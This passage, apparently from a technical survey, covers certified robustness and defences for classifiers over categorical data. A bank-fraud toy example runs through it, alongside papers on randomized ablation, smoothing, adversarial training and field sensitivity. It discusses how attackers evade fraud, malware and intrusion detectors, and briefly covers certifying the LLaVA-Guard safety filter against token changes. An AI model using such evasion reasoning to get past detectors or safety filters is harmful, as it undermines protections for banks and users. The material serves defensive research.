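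Knowing how the classifier works can make enumeration unnecessary. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls a certificate exact if it holds whenever the record is safe, and gives the example of a linear classifier, where one can calculate the record's distance to the decision boundary. Exact certificates are possible in principle for many neural networks, but the methods don't scale to large ones.

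Tree ensembles are more manageable. Such a classifier sends a record down many decision trees and adds up the scores of the leaves it reaches. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, who also proved that evading these classifiers is NP-hard, wrote the search for the smallest change as a mixed-integer linear program. This is a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. For categorical records it can take this form:

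- Every value of every field has a variable that is 0 or 1, and the variables of one field sum to 1, as in a one-hot list.
- Every leaf has a variable too. Exactly one leaf per tree is 1, and the record must pass all the tests on the way to that leaf.
- The scores of the chosen leaves must add up to a wrong decision.
- Subject to all this, the solver minimises the number of fields that lose their original value.

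The solver begins by dropping the whole-number requirement. The payment classifier amounts to three trees with one field each, and (far, new, phone) has to lose 4 of its 7 points. With fractions allowed, the smallest attack uses 1.5 changes: it changes the country fully, which removes 3 points, and the device by half, which removes 1. No real attack can use fewer, and real changes come in whole numbers, so the distance is at least 2. An attack with two changes exists, so the solver can stop. When the lower bound is still below the size of the best attack found, the solver sets one of the variables to 0 and then to 1, solves both cases, and repeats. If time runs out, the lower bound reached so far is still a valid certificate.

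Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, ran the program of Kantchelian and colleagues on forests of 5 to 125 trees with depths from 3 to 9. The running time grew exponentially, or at least as a high power, with both the depth and the number of trees. Using a tenth of the trees reduced the effort by a factor of between 10 and over 1,000. They also point out that checking whether any change within a fixed limit flips the prediction may be much easier than finding the smallest change that does, and a certificate requires only that check.

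They numbered the categories, however, and limited the largest change to any single input, so their distances do not count changed fields. If home, near and far become 0, 1 and 2, a limit of 1 lets the attacker change every field at once, but never from far to home. A certificate that counts changed fields requires running the program with the objective above, and the published running times may not apply.

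### Hiding most of the record

For classifiers too large for exact search, one can build a new classifier that decides by vote and prove guarantees about the vote. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, hide all but *k* randomly chosen fields and classify what remains with a base classifier. The new classifier returns the label that the base classifier gives most often over all choices of visible fields.

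Take a record with 20 fields, of which the base classifier sees 3 at a time. There are C(20, 3) = 1,140 such views. If an attacker changes *r* fields, C(20 − *r*, 3) of the views contain none of them. In those views the base classifier receives exactly the same input as before, so it gives the same label. Only the remaining views can change their vote, and their share is

Δ = 1 − C(20 − *r*, 3) / C(20, 3).

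At worst, every one of these views had voted for the correct label and now votes for another. The correct label's share of the vote therefore falls by at most Δ. If more than half remains, the decision stands, whatever values the attacker chose. Suppose the correct label starts with 0.80 of the vote:

| Fields changed | Views without a changed field | Δ | Lowest possible vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 969 | 0.150 | 0.650 |
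| 2 | 816 | 0.284 | 0.516 |
| 3 | 680 | 0.404 | 0.396 |

The record has a certificate for two changes but not for three. Three changes may still be unable to flip it, because the calculation assumes the least favourable arrangement of votes, and the base classifier's actual arrangement may be much more favourable.

The number of values per field does not appear in the formula, so the formula treats a field with 1,103 log entries the same as a yes-or-no field. The base classifier needs a way to represent a hidden field that differs from every real value. In a one-hot list, all zeros can represent a hidden field. A yes-or-no field stored as a single 0 or 1 needs a second position, because otherwise "hidden" would look the same as "no".

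With more than two labels, a label can win with less than half of the vote. For this case, Levine and Feizi give a second condition, which requires the correct label's share minus Δ to exceed every other label's share plus Δ. Suppose "urgent" has 0.60 of the vote on a 20-field report and the other two threat levels have 0.20 each. After one change, "urgent" could fall to 0.45, which fails the first condition, but neither of the other levels could exceed 0.35, so the certificate holds.

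### Sampling error and lost accuracy

With 1,140 views, a tester can run them all and the certificate is certain. Larger records have too many views to run, so the tester draws a random sample and calculates a lower confidence limit for the vote. Certifying two changes requires a vote above 0.784. If 800 of 1,000 sampled views give the correct label, the 99% lower limit is about 0.77, which certifies only one change. Sampling 10,000 views and getting 8,000 correct raises the limit to about 0.79, which is enough to certify two.

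The 99% applies to each record separately. Among 1,000 records certified this way, up to ten certificates could be false on average. The deployed classifier also has to sample, and Levine and Feizi let it abstain when the leading labels are too close to separate.

The larger drawback is lower accuracy, because the base classifier receives so little of the input. On images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels, the vote was right about 32% of the time when Levine and Feizi showed 5 pixels and about 97% when they showed 45. With 45 visible pixels, the median certificate covered 8 changed pixels, and even a unanimous vote could not have covered more than 11. Digits are easier to classify from a few pixels because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information, which fields in a record often don't do.

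By the same formula, to certify five changes in a network report of 20 entries, each view given to the base classifier can contain at most two entries, and about 95% of the views must agree. For the 14 changes that Bao and colleagues allowed in their malware experiments, each view can contain about 240 of the 5,000 signatures, but only if the vote is unanimous.

The certificate applies to the vote, not to the original classifier. Suppose the bank shows the base classifier one field at a time, and it votes to flag the values far, new and phone. The vote then flags every payment with at least two of these values. It certifies (far, new, phone) against one change, because all three votes are to flag it and one change affects only one vote. The vote agrees with the original classifier on 16 of the 18 payments, but it passes (far, known, web) and (near, new, web), which the original flags, so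 a bank that adopted it would let these two kinds of suspicious payment through even without an attack.

A related method avoids sampling. Hammoudeh and Lowd, in *Provable Robustness against a Union of L_0 Adversarial Attacks*, split the fields into groups and train one small model on each, so a changed field can affect only one model's vote. If seven models vote six to one, two changes leave at least four to three, so the certificate covers two changes with no probability of error. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that this is up to 3,000 times faster than earlier certified defences for this kind of attack. The method also covers poisoned training data, because each model is trained only on its own fields. However, each model uses only a fraction of the record, and fields that matter together may end up in different groups.

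### Replacing fields at random

Smoothing for discrete data replaces some fields with random values instead of hiding them, then takes a vote over the classifier's predictions on the noisy records. An altered record can produce many of the same noisy records as the original, but with different probabilities, so the proof has to compare those probabilities.

Take one yes-or-no field that the noise leaves alone with probability 0.8 and flips with probability 0.2. The original value is yes and the attacker sets it to no. Noisy records with a yes have a total probability of 0.8 under the original and 0.2 under the altered record. For noisy records with a no, the figures are reversed. Suppose the correct label has 0.9 of the vote on the original. The vote drops most if its support lies where the altered record seldom goes. That means all the noisy records with a yes, which use up 0.8 of the 0.9,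 and half of those with a no, which supply the other 0.1. Under the altered record this support is worth

0.2 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.6,

so the decision survives one change. Subtracting the largest possible difference between the two distributions, 0.6, from 0.9 would have left only 0.3 and no certificate.

The calculation is a knapsack problem that is easy to solve because it permits fractions. It fills a limited capacity, starting with the items that are best for the attacker, and may take only part of the last one. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness* uses this ordering to obtain the best bound possible from the vote alone, but the bound is still conservative for any particular classifier. On the handwritten digits, its median certificate covered 4 pixels, compared with 8 for hiding pixels.

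Replacement also works poorly on sparse records if every field has the same chance of changing. Suppose a program has 50 of the 5,000 malware signatures. Noise that flips each signature with probability 0.1 removes about 5 of the 50 and adds about 495 others, so most of the signatures the base classifier receives are noise. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) address this in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* by using separate probabilities for adding and removing an entry.

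### What greedy certification proves

Voting methods replace the classifier, but Bao, Han and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding the Robustness Against Evasion Attack on Categorical Data*, propose using a greedy search to certify an existing one. The classifier must be measurable, a technical condition that practically every classifier meets, and must satisfy a "mild smoothness constraint". In related papers by the same group, smoothness means that the gradient and curvature stay within fixed limits, which give a lower bound on the submodularity ratio γ.

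A greedy search is an attack, so its failure alone certifies nothing. But its guarantee can be turned around. If greedy search always achieves at least 1 − *e*^−γ of the best possible drop in the margin, and on some record it achieves a drop of *G*, then

best possible drop ≤ *G* / (1 − *e*^−γ).

If the right-hand side is smaller than the margin, no attack within the budget can flip the record. With *G* = 2 and γ = 1, an attack can lower the margin by at most 3.2. This bound certifies a record with a margin of 3.5 but not one with a margin of 3, although greedy search failed to flip either. With γ = 0.5, the bound rises to 5.1 and neither record can be certified.

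Greedy certification therefore gives a true lower bound on the distance only if there is a proven lower bound on γ. If γ is an estimate, or if the tester assumes the greedy attack is the best one, the result is an approximation, and the tester may certify a record that an attacker can flip within the budget.

Smoothness doesn't remove this problem. A score containing the term 5*bc* has a modest gradient and curvature, yet greedy search still misses the earlier pair of changes, b and c. Its failure to find an attack therefore does not certify the record. The formula certifies nothing for this classifier, because γ is 0 and the limit on the best drop is infinite. For a deep network, proving useful limits on the gradient and curvature over all the relevant inputs may be as hard as the original problem.

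In *Attack-free Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Robustness on Categorical Data*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024) reduce computation by scoring robustness without running an attack, partly from how sensitive the classifier's attributions are to each field. Such a score may help compare classifiers, but it gives neither a lower nor an upper bound on how much a record must change to be flipped.

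### Certified results from 2026

Published certificates for tabular records remain small. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, combine replacement noise on categories with Gaussian noise on measurements. They show that separate certificates for the categories and the measurements cannot be combined into one for the whole record, because an attacker who stays within both limits may still flip the decision by changing both at once.

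Delattre and colleagues tested this on census records with a linear classifier that predicts income. With no categorical fields changed, they could certify over 30% of the records against numerical changes of up to 1.9 standard deviations. With two categorical fields changed, they could certify no records against numerical changes beyond 0.75 standard deviations. They present this as a sanity check, and it should be read as one because one can compute the worst combined attack on a linear classifier exactly, by adding the largest categorical drops to the largest numerical one, without adding noise or losing accuracy.

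Their main experiment uses LLaVA-Guard, a model that classifies whether a text and an image are unsafe in combination. Each text token, a word or part of one, is in effect a categorical field whose possible values are the whole vocabulary. When the attacker could replace any tokens, the certificates covered an average of 1.02 tokens with noise on the text alone, and 0.33 when they also had to cover changes to the image. Delattre and colleagues explain these low averages by noting that changing one or two words in an unsafe prompt often does change the decision. They may be right, but small certificates aren't evidence for it, because the method can certify fewer changes than the model can actually withstand.

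These certificates protect only the "unsafe" label. In *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues argue that this one-sided protection fits many real attacks, because a spammer wants spam to look legitimate and never the reverse. It also allows a lower threshold, though lowering the threshold causes more false alarms. If the bank flags a 20-field payment whenever 30% of the views vote for fraud, a vote of 0.80 certifies three changes instead of two. Delattre and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0046%, so the filter blocks an input even if only one in 20,000 of its noisy versions looks unsafe. Certified budgets at such a low threshold mean little without the filter's false-alarm rate on harmless inputs.

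*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies records that mix counts with yes-or-no flags, but treats the flags as continuous numbers. The certified distances are at most 0.15, and switching a flag takes a change of at least 0.5 before rounding, so no attacker within the certified limit can switch one. The paper calls its certificate conservative for this reason, but the certificate doesn't cover an intruder who can switch a flag. The paper leaves noise designed for discrete fields to future work. It also found that tree ensembles not trained on noisy data mostly abstained, so a defender can't expect useful results from adding this kind of certificate to an existing fraud detector.

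### Prices, fixed fields and dependent fields

Most of these certificates count only how many fields change, not what each change costs, but they still give a lower bound on the cost of an attack. If a record is certified against any single change, a successful attack must change at least two fields, so it costs at least as much as the two cheapest changes to different fields. For (far, new, phone), with the prices given earlier, these are $1 for the channel and $10 for routing through a near country. The fraudster therefore needs at least $11, and in this case $11 is enough. In general the bound will be too low, because the cheapest changes may have no effect.

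A certificate that assumes the attacker can change every field is still valid when some fields can't be changed, but it is pessimistic. A defender who is sure which fields are fixed can do better by always showing them to the base classifier and hiding only the others. Suppose the attacker can't change 10 of the 20 fields. If each view contains those 10 and one of the rest, two changes affect only 20% of the views, so a vote of 0.80 still certifies two changes, while the base classifier sees 11 fields instead of 3. But if an attacker can change even one of the 10 fields assumed to be fixed, the certificate doesn't hold against that attacker, because the field appears in every view.

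Dependent fields are more dangerous because one action can change several of them and so use more of the budget than it seems to. A certificate for one changed field does not cover a new loan term that also alters the instalment, and a certificate for five does not cover an entry inserted at the start of a log, which may alter all 20 positions. To protect against such actions, a defender has to count actions instead of fields and work out how many views, or how many models in a vote, each action can affect.

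## Whether sensitive fields explain vulnerability

A defender who can't certify a classifier against every change may hope that protecting a few fields will be enough. Bao and colleagues encourage this hope by calling sensitive features "one of the key origins" of vulnerability in classifiers with categorical inputs. Their claim is useful to a defender only if it means that a few fields account for most successful attacks, so that protecting those fields would stop them. If it means only that attackers succeed by changing fields that the classifier responds to, it is true by definition.

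### What field scores imply about attacks

Take a field's sensitivity to be the share of records that its best replacement flips. With a budget of 1, the attacker flips every record that at least one field can flip, so his success rate has a lower and an upper limit:

largest sensitivity ≤ success rate ≤ sum of the sensitivities.

Among the eight flagged payments, the sensitivities are 5/8 for the country, 4/8 for the device and 5/8 for the channel. The success rate is therefore at least 5/8, the largest of the three. Their sum, 14/8, is an upper bound, but it exceeds 1 and so doesn't narrow the range. The true rate is 7/8.

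One highly sensitive field is enough to make a classifier vulnerable, but a classifier can also be vulnerable without one. If each of 100 fields flips a different 1% of the records, an attacker can flip any record by changing one field, although no field has a sensitivity above 1%. When the attacker can change more than one field, the sensitivities no longer set an upper limit on vulnerability, because a record that needs two changes, such as (far, new, phone), adds nothing to any field's sensitivity.

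A better test of the claim is to protect the most sensitive field and attack again. The country is the most sensitive field by average drop in points and ties for first by flipped payments. Suppose the bank verifies the country of every payment, so that a fraudster can't change it. With a budget of 1, he gets six of the eight flagged payments through, down from seven, because changing the device or the channel works for most of them. With a budget of 2, he still gets all eight through. Protecting the country achieves little because the fraudster can change other fields instead.

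### The information-theoretic argument

In their 2022 paper on certification, Bao and colleagues used an information-theoretic analysis of adversarial risk, which is the classifier's expected error rate under attack, to identify the factors that make it vulnerable. They cite this analysis in their later paper on their attack FEAT for the claim that changing more sensitive features can produce higher risk.

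Analyses of this kind build on a simple decomposition. The error rate under attack on new records is the sum of three terms:

- the error rate on the training records without an attack,
- the extra errors that the attacker can cause on the training records,
- the gap between the error rates under attack on new records and on training records.

Field sensitivity relates to the extra errors, while the gap depends on how much the classifier has memorised. *Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification* (2021) measures this memorisation with conditional mutual information (CMI), a quantity from information theory, for classifiers that can give one input several labels. If the training data were collected in pairs of records and a coin toss decided which record of each pair to train on, CMI would measure how much the trained classifier reveals about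 the tosses to someone who can see all the pairs. This ranges from nothing, if the classifier has ignored its training records, to the result of every toss, if it has memorised them.

For *n* training records, a standard theorem limits the average gap to

√(2 × CMI / *n*).

The theorem applies to any loss between 0 and 1, so it covers errors under attack as well as ordinary errors. But its limit is useful only if the classifier memorises very little. If the classifier reveals every toss, the limit is about 1.18, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1. With the roughly 194,000 training records in the network reports, guaranteeing a gap of at most 5 percentage points would require the classifier to reveal no more than about 350 bits, the equivalent of 350 of the 194,000 tosses. A large neural network may well reveal more than that.

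For the extra errors, *Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification* uses the classifier's input weights. It combines the labels' weight vectors to make the result as long as possible. With a single label, the result's length is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. This length matters because an input change of length ε can move an additive score by at most ε times that length.

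This works poorly for categories. The payment classifier's list of points has a length of √19, about 4.36, and swapping one category for another has a length of √2. The limit on what one change can remove is the product of the two, about 6.2 points, but the largest possible drop is 3. Every flagged payment has a margin of 3.5 or less, so the limit doesn't rule out a flip for any of them.

A limit that depends only on the length of the weight vector also can't show whether a few fields cause the vulnerability. Suppose one classifier gives 1 point to each of 5,000 yes-or-no fields, and another gives 70.7 points to a single field and ignores the rest. Their weight vectors have the same length, so the limit is the same, but changing one field can move the first score by only 1 point and the second by 70.7. A theorem about sensitive categorical fields must therefore be based on the number of changed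 fields and the separate effect of each field.

If a theorem linking sensitivity to risk gives only an upper limit on risk, it supports a weaker conclusion than Bao and colleagues draw from it. Low sensitivity would guarantee low risk, but risk could also be low when sensitivity is high. For example, a field can move the score by 3 points on every record without changing any classification if all the margins exceed 3. Bao and colleagues report that their experiments confirmed the influence of the factors they identified. This supports the direction of the effect, but a defender would need to know its size to predict how many classifications an attacker could change.

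### Overlap between attacked fields and sensitive fields

Comparing the fields that attacks select with the most sensitive fields gives more direct evidence. Bao and colleagues made this comparison for FEAT, which begins by ranking fields by their gradients. On the health records, with 4,130 diagnosis codes, the seven codes that the ranking step selected most often were all among the 20 most sensitive. If seven codes were picked at random, an average of 7 × 20/4,130, or about 0.03, would be among those 20, and the probability that all seven would be is about 2 in 10^17.

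On the network reports, the five most selected features were also among the 20 most sensitive, but it is unclear what counts as a feature. Bao and colleagues count 1,103 features, which is the number of possible log entries, while an attack changes one of 20 positions. If they ranked positions, the top 20 includes every position, and the overlap would occur whatever the sensitivities were.

*Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data*, an earlier study by Wang and colleagues, used the same two sources of data and found a much weaker overlap. They looked for a single set of features that would help an attacker with many records at once. To choose the set, they added up the attack's gains over all the records and used OMPGS, the greedy search with gradient shortlists. They then checked how the chosen features ranked by average one-at-a-time sensitivity. The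 table compares their results with the average for features picked at random.

| Data | Features selected | In the most sensitive half | Expected by chance | In the top 12% | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network reports | 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Health records | 7 | 5 | 3.5 | 3 | 0.84 |

If the features were picked at random, at least two of five would fall in the top 12% about 11% of the time, and at least three of seven about 4% of the time. Wang and colleagues don't say why they chose 12%, and if they chose it after seeing the ranking, the overlap would look stronger than it is. They say they have no theoretical explanation for the overlap.

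All seven of the codes that FEAT favoured were in the top 0.5% for sensitivity, whereas two of the seven chosen by Wang and colleagues were in the less sensitive half. The way the features were selected may explain part of this difference. FEAT's count favours codes that are useful repeatedly, while a search for a joint set favours features that flip records the earlier choices could not, and such features can have low average sensitivity. Wang and colleagues also attacked a network whose parameters had to be positive, which may have changed both rankings.

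### Circular evidence and attacks without gradients

The overlap in FEAT is partly circular. The ranking step selects fields whose gradients suggest a large effect on the score, and the sensitivity measure records how much the score changes when the field does. The overlap is therefore evidence that gradients predict sensitivity well, but it does not show that the attack had to change sensitive fields to succeed.

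FEAT-B, the FEAT variant that draws its candidate fields at random, is more informative. If a few sensitive fields caused most flips, random candidates should do worst on the data where sensitivity is most concentrated. The table lists the sensitivities Bao and colleagues report alongside the two success rates.

| Data and budget | Average sensitivity of the fields | Random candidates | Gradient candidates |
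|---|---|---|---|
| Network reports, 5 | One above 0.5, the rest below 0.2 | 74% | 92% |
| Health records, 6 | One at 0.24, most below 0.04 | 94% | 94% |
| Malware signatures, 14 | All between 0.435 and 0.502 | 87% | 91% |

The network reports fit the claim. With random candidates, raising the budget from 5 changes to 6 increased the success rate by only one percentage point, so an extra change hardly made up for missing the sensitive fields. The malware data also fit, in that random candidates do nearly as well when all fields are about equally sensitive. But they also show that a classifier can be highly vulnerable without a small group of sensitive fields.

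The health records seem to contradict the claim, because sensitivity is concentrated there and random candidates did just as well. However, FEAT-B used an average of 7,108 queries on these records, enough to try many candidates. A random tenth of the 4,130 codes has an 88% chance of including at least one of the 20 most sensitive. FEAT-B may therefore have relied on the same sensitive codes and taken longer to find them.

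The greedy search FSGS uses no gradients either, and it flipped at least 80% of the records in each data set, so gradients aren't necessary for finding flips. But FSGS selects fields by how much they change the score, so it would also tend to pick sensitive fields even when others would have worked.

A tester can avoid the circularity by listing every one-field change that flips the classification of a network report, then counting the reports that can be flipped by changing a field other than the most sensitive one. For larger budgets, the tester can hold the most sensitive fields fixed, as in the example of the verified country, repeat the attack and measure how far the success rate falls. The overlap studies show which fields attacks change most often, but measuring how much attacks depend on those fields requires a test like this.

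### Penalising sensitivity during training

Defences that reduce sensitivity provide another test of the claim: if it is right, they should also reduce vulnerability. Zhou and colleagues built such a defence from their attack-free score, Integrated Gradient-Smoothed Gradient (IGSG), which measures two properties that their theory links to risk. The integrated gradients measure how strongly the output depends on each field. The smoothed gradient concerns the classifier's decision boundary. Smoothing a gradient generally means averaging it over randomly altered copies of a record, so one unusually steep point does not dominate.

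To turn the score into a defence, Zhou and colleagues use it as a penalty during training, which suppresses the sensitivity of the fields. The training algorithm then minimises

ordinary loss + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much a low penalty counts compared with a good fit to the training data. They report that this improves accuracy under attack by about 0.4% to 12.2% on average compared with the best existing robust training methods, especially on data with many dimensions.

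An earlier result shows how closely attribution penalties can be related to training on attacked records. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) adds integrated gradients of the loss to the training objective, with the original record *x* as the baseline and the worst permitted record *x′* as the endpoint. By completeness, these attributions add up to the difference between the two losses. In the simplest case the objective is therefore

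loss(*x*) + max over *x′* of [loss(*x′*) − loss(*x*)] = max over *x′* of loss(*x′*).

If a record has a loss of 0.2 and the worst permitted change raises it to 1.5, the attributions add up to the increase of 1.3. Adding them to the original loss gives an objective of 1.5, which is the worst-case loss. Penalising the attributions is then the same as adversarial training, which minimises the worst-case loss.

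This equivalence depends on finding the worst record, which an attack-free method doesn't search for. With a fixed baseline, the attributions add up to the difference between the record and that baseline, which gives little information about the worst change an attacker could make. The proof therefore doesn't apply to such a penalty, though the penalty can still work in practice.

Lower sensitivity also doesn't always mean fewer flips. Suppose the bank divides all its points by 10 and flags payments at 0.4 instead of 4. Every drop in the score becomes a tenth as large, but all 18 decisions and every minimum adversarial distance stay the same. The ordinary training loss discourages shrinking the scores because it rewards confident ones, but a penalty could still shrink them more than it reduces the number of flips. A tester should therefore compare sensitivities by counting changed labels,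 or divide each drop by the record's margin.

A penalty can also flatten the gradients around real records while replacing a category still has a large effect. Gradient-guided attacks would then fail more often, even though category changes that fool the classifier would still exist. The choice of attack can also affect the success rate more than the penalty reportedly does. On the network reports of Bao and colleagues, for example, FEAT's success rate was 33 percentage points higher than GradAttack's. A gain of 12 points is therefore convincing only if it holds under the strongest attacks available, including some that don't use gradients.

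### Training on altered records

Adversarial training generates altered records during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly, so it requires a fast attack. The greedy search of Xu and colleagues took 35 seconds per network report, and at that rate one pass over 100,000 training records would take 40 days. Their own attack, PCAA, took 12 to 15 seconds per report. One pass would still take two weeks or more at that rate, but PCAA can process many records at once.

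Their defence, PADVT, alternates between attacking and learning. For each batch of training records, it uses PCAA to produce altered records, then updates the classifier's parameters to lower the loss on them. In symbols, with θ for the parameters and π for PCAA's category probabilities, PADVT solves

min over θ of max over π of [expected loss − λ × excess changes],

and it adjusts λ as training goes on. Xu and colleagues adapted TRADES in the same way, a method from image research that trains separately for accuracy and for stable outputs under attack.

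Earlier defences for text assumed that words with similar meanings have similar embeddings, and either moved the embeddings slightly or mixed those of permitted substitutes. That assumption has no obvious equivalent for log entries or diagnosis codes. Xu and colleagues report that their defence, which does not make this assumption, performs about as well as the earlier ones on text and has advantages over other defences for categorical data.

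Adversarial training does not target sensitivity directly, but we can work out its effect on a classifier that adds up points. The worst attack on such a classifier makes the changes with the largest drops. For (far, new, phone), the drops are 3 for the country and 2 each for the device and the channel. With a budget of 1, the worst attack changes the country, so lowering the country's points weakens the attack until the country's drop matches the others. Weakening a field whose drop is never among the largest would not affect the worst attack. Adversarial training therefore tends to spread the decision more evenly over the strongest fields, as far as accuracy allows. A neural network can also learn to require agreement among several fields, so that a single change no longer flips the decision.

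The gain applies to the budget and attack used in training. A classifier that withstands PCAA with two changes may still fail against three, or against two changes that PCAA doesn't find. Where fields have few values, a tester can check for these failures by trying every combination of values in the most promising fields.

### Robust embeddings for trees

PADVT needs a classifier with gradients, but tree ensembles, which lack them, are often more accurate on tabular data. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) address this in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* by training a robust neural network and reusing its embeddings in random forests or boosted trees. They learn the embeddings by alternating minimisation, which optimises two linked sets of quantities in turn, and then train the trees in the ordinary way. They report that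 the trees are robust without any adversarial training of their own and remain highly accurate.

A network can be made more robust by giving similar embeddings to two categories that an attacker can easily exchange, because the exchange then changes its output less. This would lower the sensitivity of the field. Similar embeddings aren't enough for trees, however. If the embeddings of home, near and far are the numbers 0, 0.1 and 0.2, a tree can still split at 0.15 and treat far payments completely differently. Trees depend on the order of the numbers, not the distances between them, so only identical embeddings would prevent such a split.

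The reported success suggests that the trees usually relied less on such small differences, or that the embeddings removed some of them. Either way, a tester has to attack the trees themselves, because the network can be robust even if the trees are not.

### Spreading the decision over more fields

The idea of protecting a classifier by relying on more fields is older than all these methods, and additive classifiers show most clearly how it works. The hardness of evasion is the average minimum adversarial distance over the malicious records. The weight evenness says how equally the classifier distributes its weights. One way to measure it is to sort the *n* weights by size, from largest to smallest, and let *F*(*k*) be the share of the total that belongs to the first *k*. Then

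evenness = 2/(*n* − 1) × [*n* − Σ *F*(*k*)], summed over *k* from 1 to *n*.

This is 1 if all the weights are equal and 0 if one field has all the weight.

For example, two spam filters might each have ten yes-or-no fields whose weights add up to 10, and flag any message that scores 5 or more. The even filter gives each field a weight of 1. The uneven one gives six fields weights of 4, 2, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 and the other four a weight of 0.25 each, for an evenness of 0.42. A spam message that contains all ten features scores 10 under both. To get below 5, the spammer has to remove six features under the even filter but only two under the uneven one.

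Spreading sensitivity evenly across features doesn't protect a classifier if the margins are small. If the even filter flagged messages only at a score of 10, removing any one feature would be enough to evade it. The malware classifier of Bao and colleagues may be a practical example, since its signatures have similar sensitivities and FEAT still flipped the classification of most programs.

Zhang and colleagues, whose study first appeared in 2015, investigated how the choice of fields affects security. Feature selection normally drops fields that add little accuracy, including those that repeat what other fields already show. But repeated information is what forces an attacker to make more changes, so ordinary feature selection can make a classifier easier to evade. They proposed choosing the set of fields that maximises

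accuracy + λ × hardness of evasion.

Suppose a set of 3 fields gives an accuracy of 0.95 and a hardness of 1.8, and a set of 20 fields gives 0.94 and 6. Each set's score is its accuracy plus λ times its hardness. With λ = 0, the first set scores higher. With λ = 0.01, the scores are 0.968 and 1.00, so the second set scores higher. The method trains a classifier for each candidate set and adds or removes one field at a time. This is a greedy search, so it may miss the best set.

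In principle this is the most direct of these defences, because it measures how much of an input an attacker has to change. For an additive classifier, if changes to all fields count equally towards this distance, it is easy to calculate exactly, so the gain can't be due to a weak attack. For other classifiers the method has to estimate the distance with a search, and a weak search makes a set of fields look safer than it is.

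The table compares the defences. It includes a suggestion from Bao and colleagues that adding noise to the classifier's scores might help against FEAT, which needs those scores to guide its search.

| Defence | Intended effect | How the gain could disappear |
|---|---|---|
| IGSG penalty | Lower sensitivity | Scores shrink or gradients flatten without fewer flips |
| PADVT | Fewer flips, often by spreading the decision | A larger budget, or changes that PCAA misses |
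| Robust embeddings | Lower sensitivity to exchanging categories | Trees split between similar embeddings |
| Adversarial feature selection | Decision spread over more fields | A weak search overestimates the distance |
| Noisy scores | Harder search | The attacker averages repeated queries or works from labels |

### When the sensitive field is also the informative one

A classifier often depends on a field because the field helps predict the class. Wang and colleagues note that highly sensitive attributes can both help separate the classes and make the classifier more vulnerable. They add that successful attacks can reveal which attributes matter in the training data, which may be confidential.

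Bao and colleagues' network classifier predicts an intruder's next action from the previous 20. In their data, the most sensitive feature of a network report is number 19, which is the most recent action if positions are numbered from 0. That action is a natural clue to what an intruder will do next, so a defence that made the classifier ignore it would probably reduce accuracy.

Giving up accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness. When Wang and colleagues forced their model's parameters to be positive, its accuracy on the network data fell from 96.0% to 88.7%, and the OMPGS attack needed fewer changes than before. Robustness improves only if the model can rely more on other fields.

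A made-up example shows what the trade-off can look like. Suppose one yes-or-no field, the strong one, points to the correct label on 95% of records. Each of nine weak fields does so on 70%, and all ten err independently. The classifier takes a vote of the fields, and the strong field may get more than one vote. The table gives the accuracy without an attack, after the worst change to one field, and after the worst change to one field when the attacker can't alter the strong one.

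| Fields in the vote | No attack | One change | One change, strong field protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong field only | 95.0% | 0% | 95.0% |
| Nine weak fields | 90.1% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| All ten, strong field counts 2 votes | 96.2% | 71.6% | 87.9% |
| All ten, strong field counts 4 votes | 96.9% | 44.9% | 93.6% |

Dropping the strong field lowers accuracy by about 5 points compared with using it alone, but makes the vote much more robust. Keeping it with two votes is better in most respects, giving 96.2% accuracy without an attack and almost the same accuracy after one change as the weak fields alone. Giving it four votes instead adds less than one point without an attack and loses 27 points under attack. In this case, the conflict between accuracy and robustness becomes serious only when the classifier relies on the strong field more than necessary.

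Real fields are rarely independent. If the nine weak fields mostly err on the same inputs, their combined vote is less accurate and the classifier has to depend more on the strong field. The best weights also depend on what the attacker can change. Giving the strong field two votes is safer than giving it four if it is a customer's claim about his own income, but four votes are better if it comes from a source the attacker can't alter, since its high sensitivity is then harmless. A defender who can verify a sensitive field may therefore gain more from doing so than from training the classifier to rely on it less.

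## Which records and which classes are easiest to flip

If the bank verifies the country of every payment, a fraudster can still get six of the eight flagged payments through with one change. The other two, (far, new, phone) and (far, new, web), need two changes. Some records are easier to flip than others whichever field the bank protects, and knowing which ones helps the bank decide what to send to a human reviewer.

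### Three meanings of exposure

Exposure can mean the minimum adversarial distance for a single record, and it usually means the attack success rate at a fixed budget for a class. With one change and no protected fields, an attacker can flip 7 of the 8 flagged payments and 8 of the 10 unflagged ones. For example, moving (home, known, web) to a far country raises its total from 1 to 4. The only unflagged payments that no single change can flip are (home, known, app) and (near, known, app).

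By this measure the two classes are almost equally exposed, but a fraudster has no reason to get a payment flagged. The third meaning, expected harm, counts only the flips an attacker wants and weights them by what they cost:

expected harm = Σ Pr(*x*) × loss(*x*), summed over the records *x* that the attacker wants to flip and can.

Suppose all eight flagged payments are fraudulent, seven of them are worth $100 each, and (far, new, phone) is worth $5,000. With one change per payment, the success rate is 88%, but the frauds that get through are worth $700 out of $5,700, or 12%. With two changes, all eight get through and the bank loses the full $5,700.

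Pooling the classes can be even more misleading. If we include the 992 legitimate payments from the earlier example, one change flips 999 of the 1,000 payments, but only seven of those flips let a fraud through. The other 992 cause false alarms, which would matter to an attacker who wanted to overwhelm the bank's analysts, so the harm depends on the attacker's goal.

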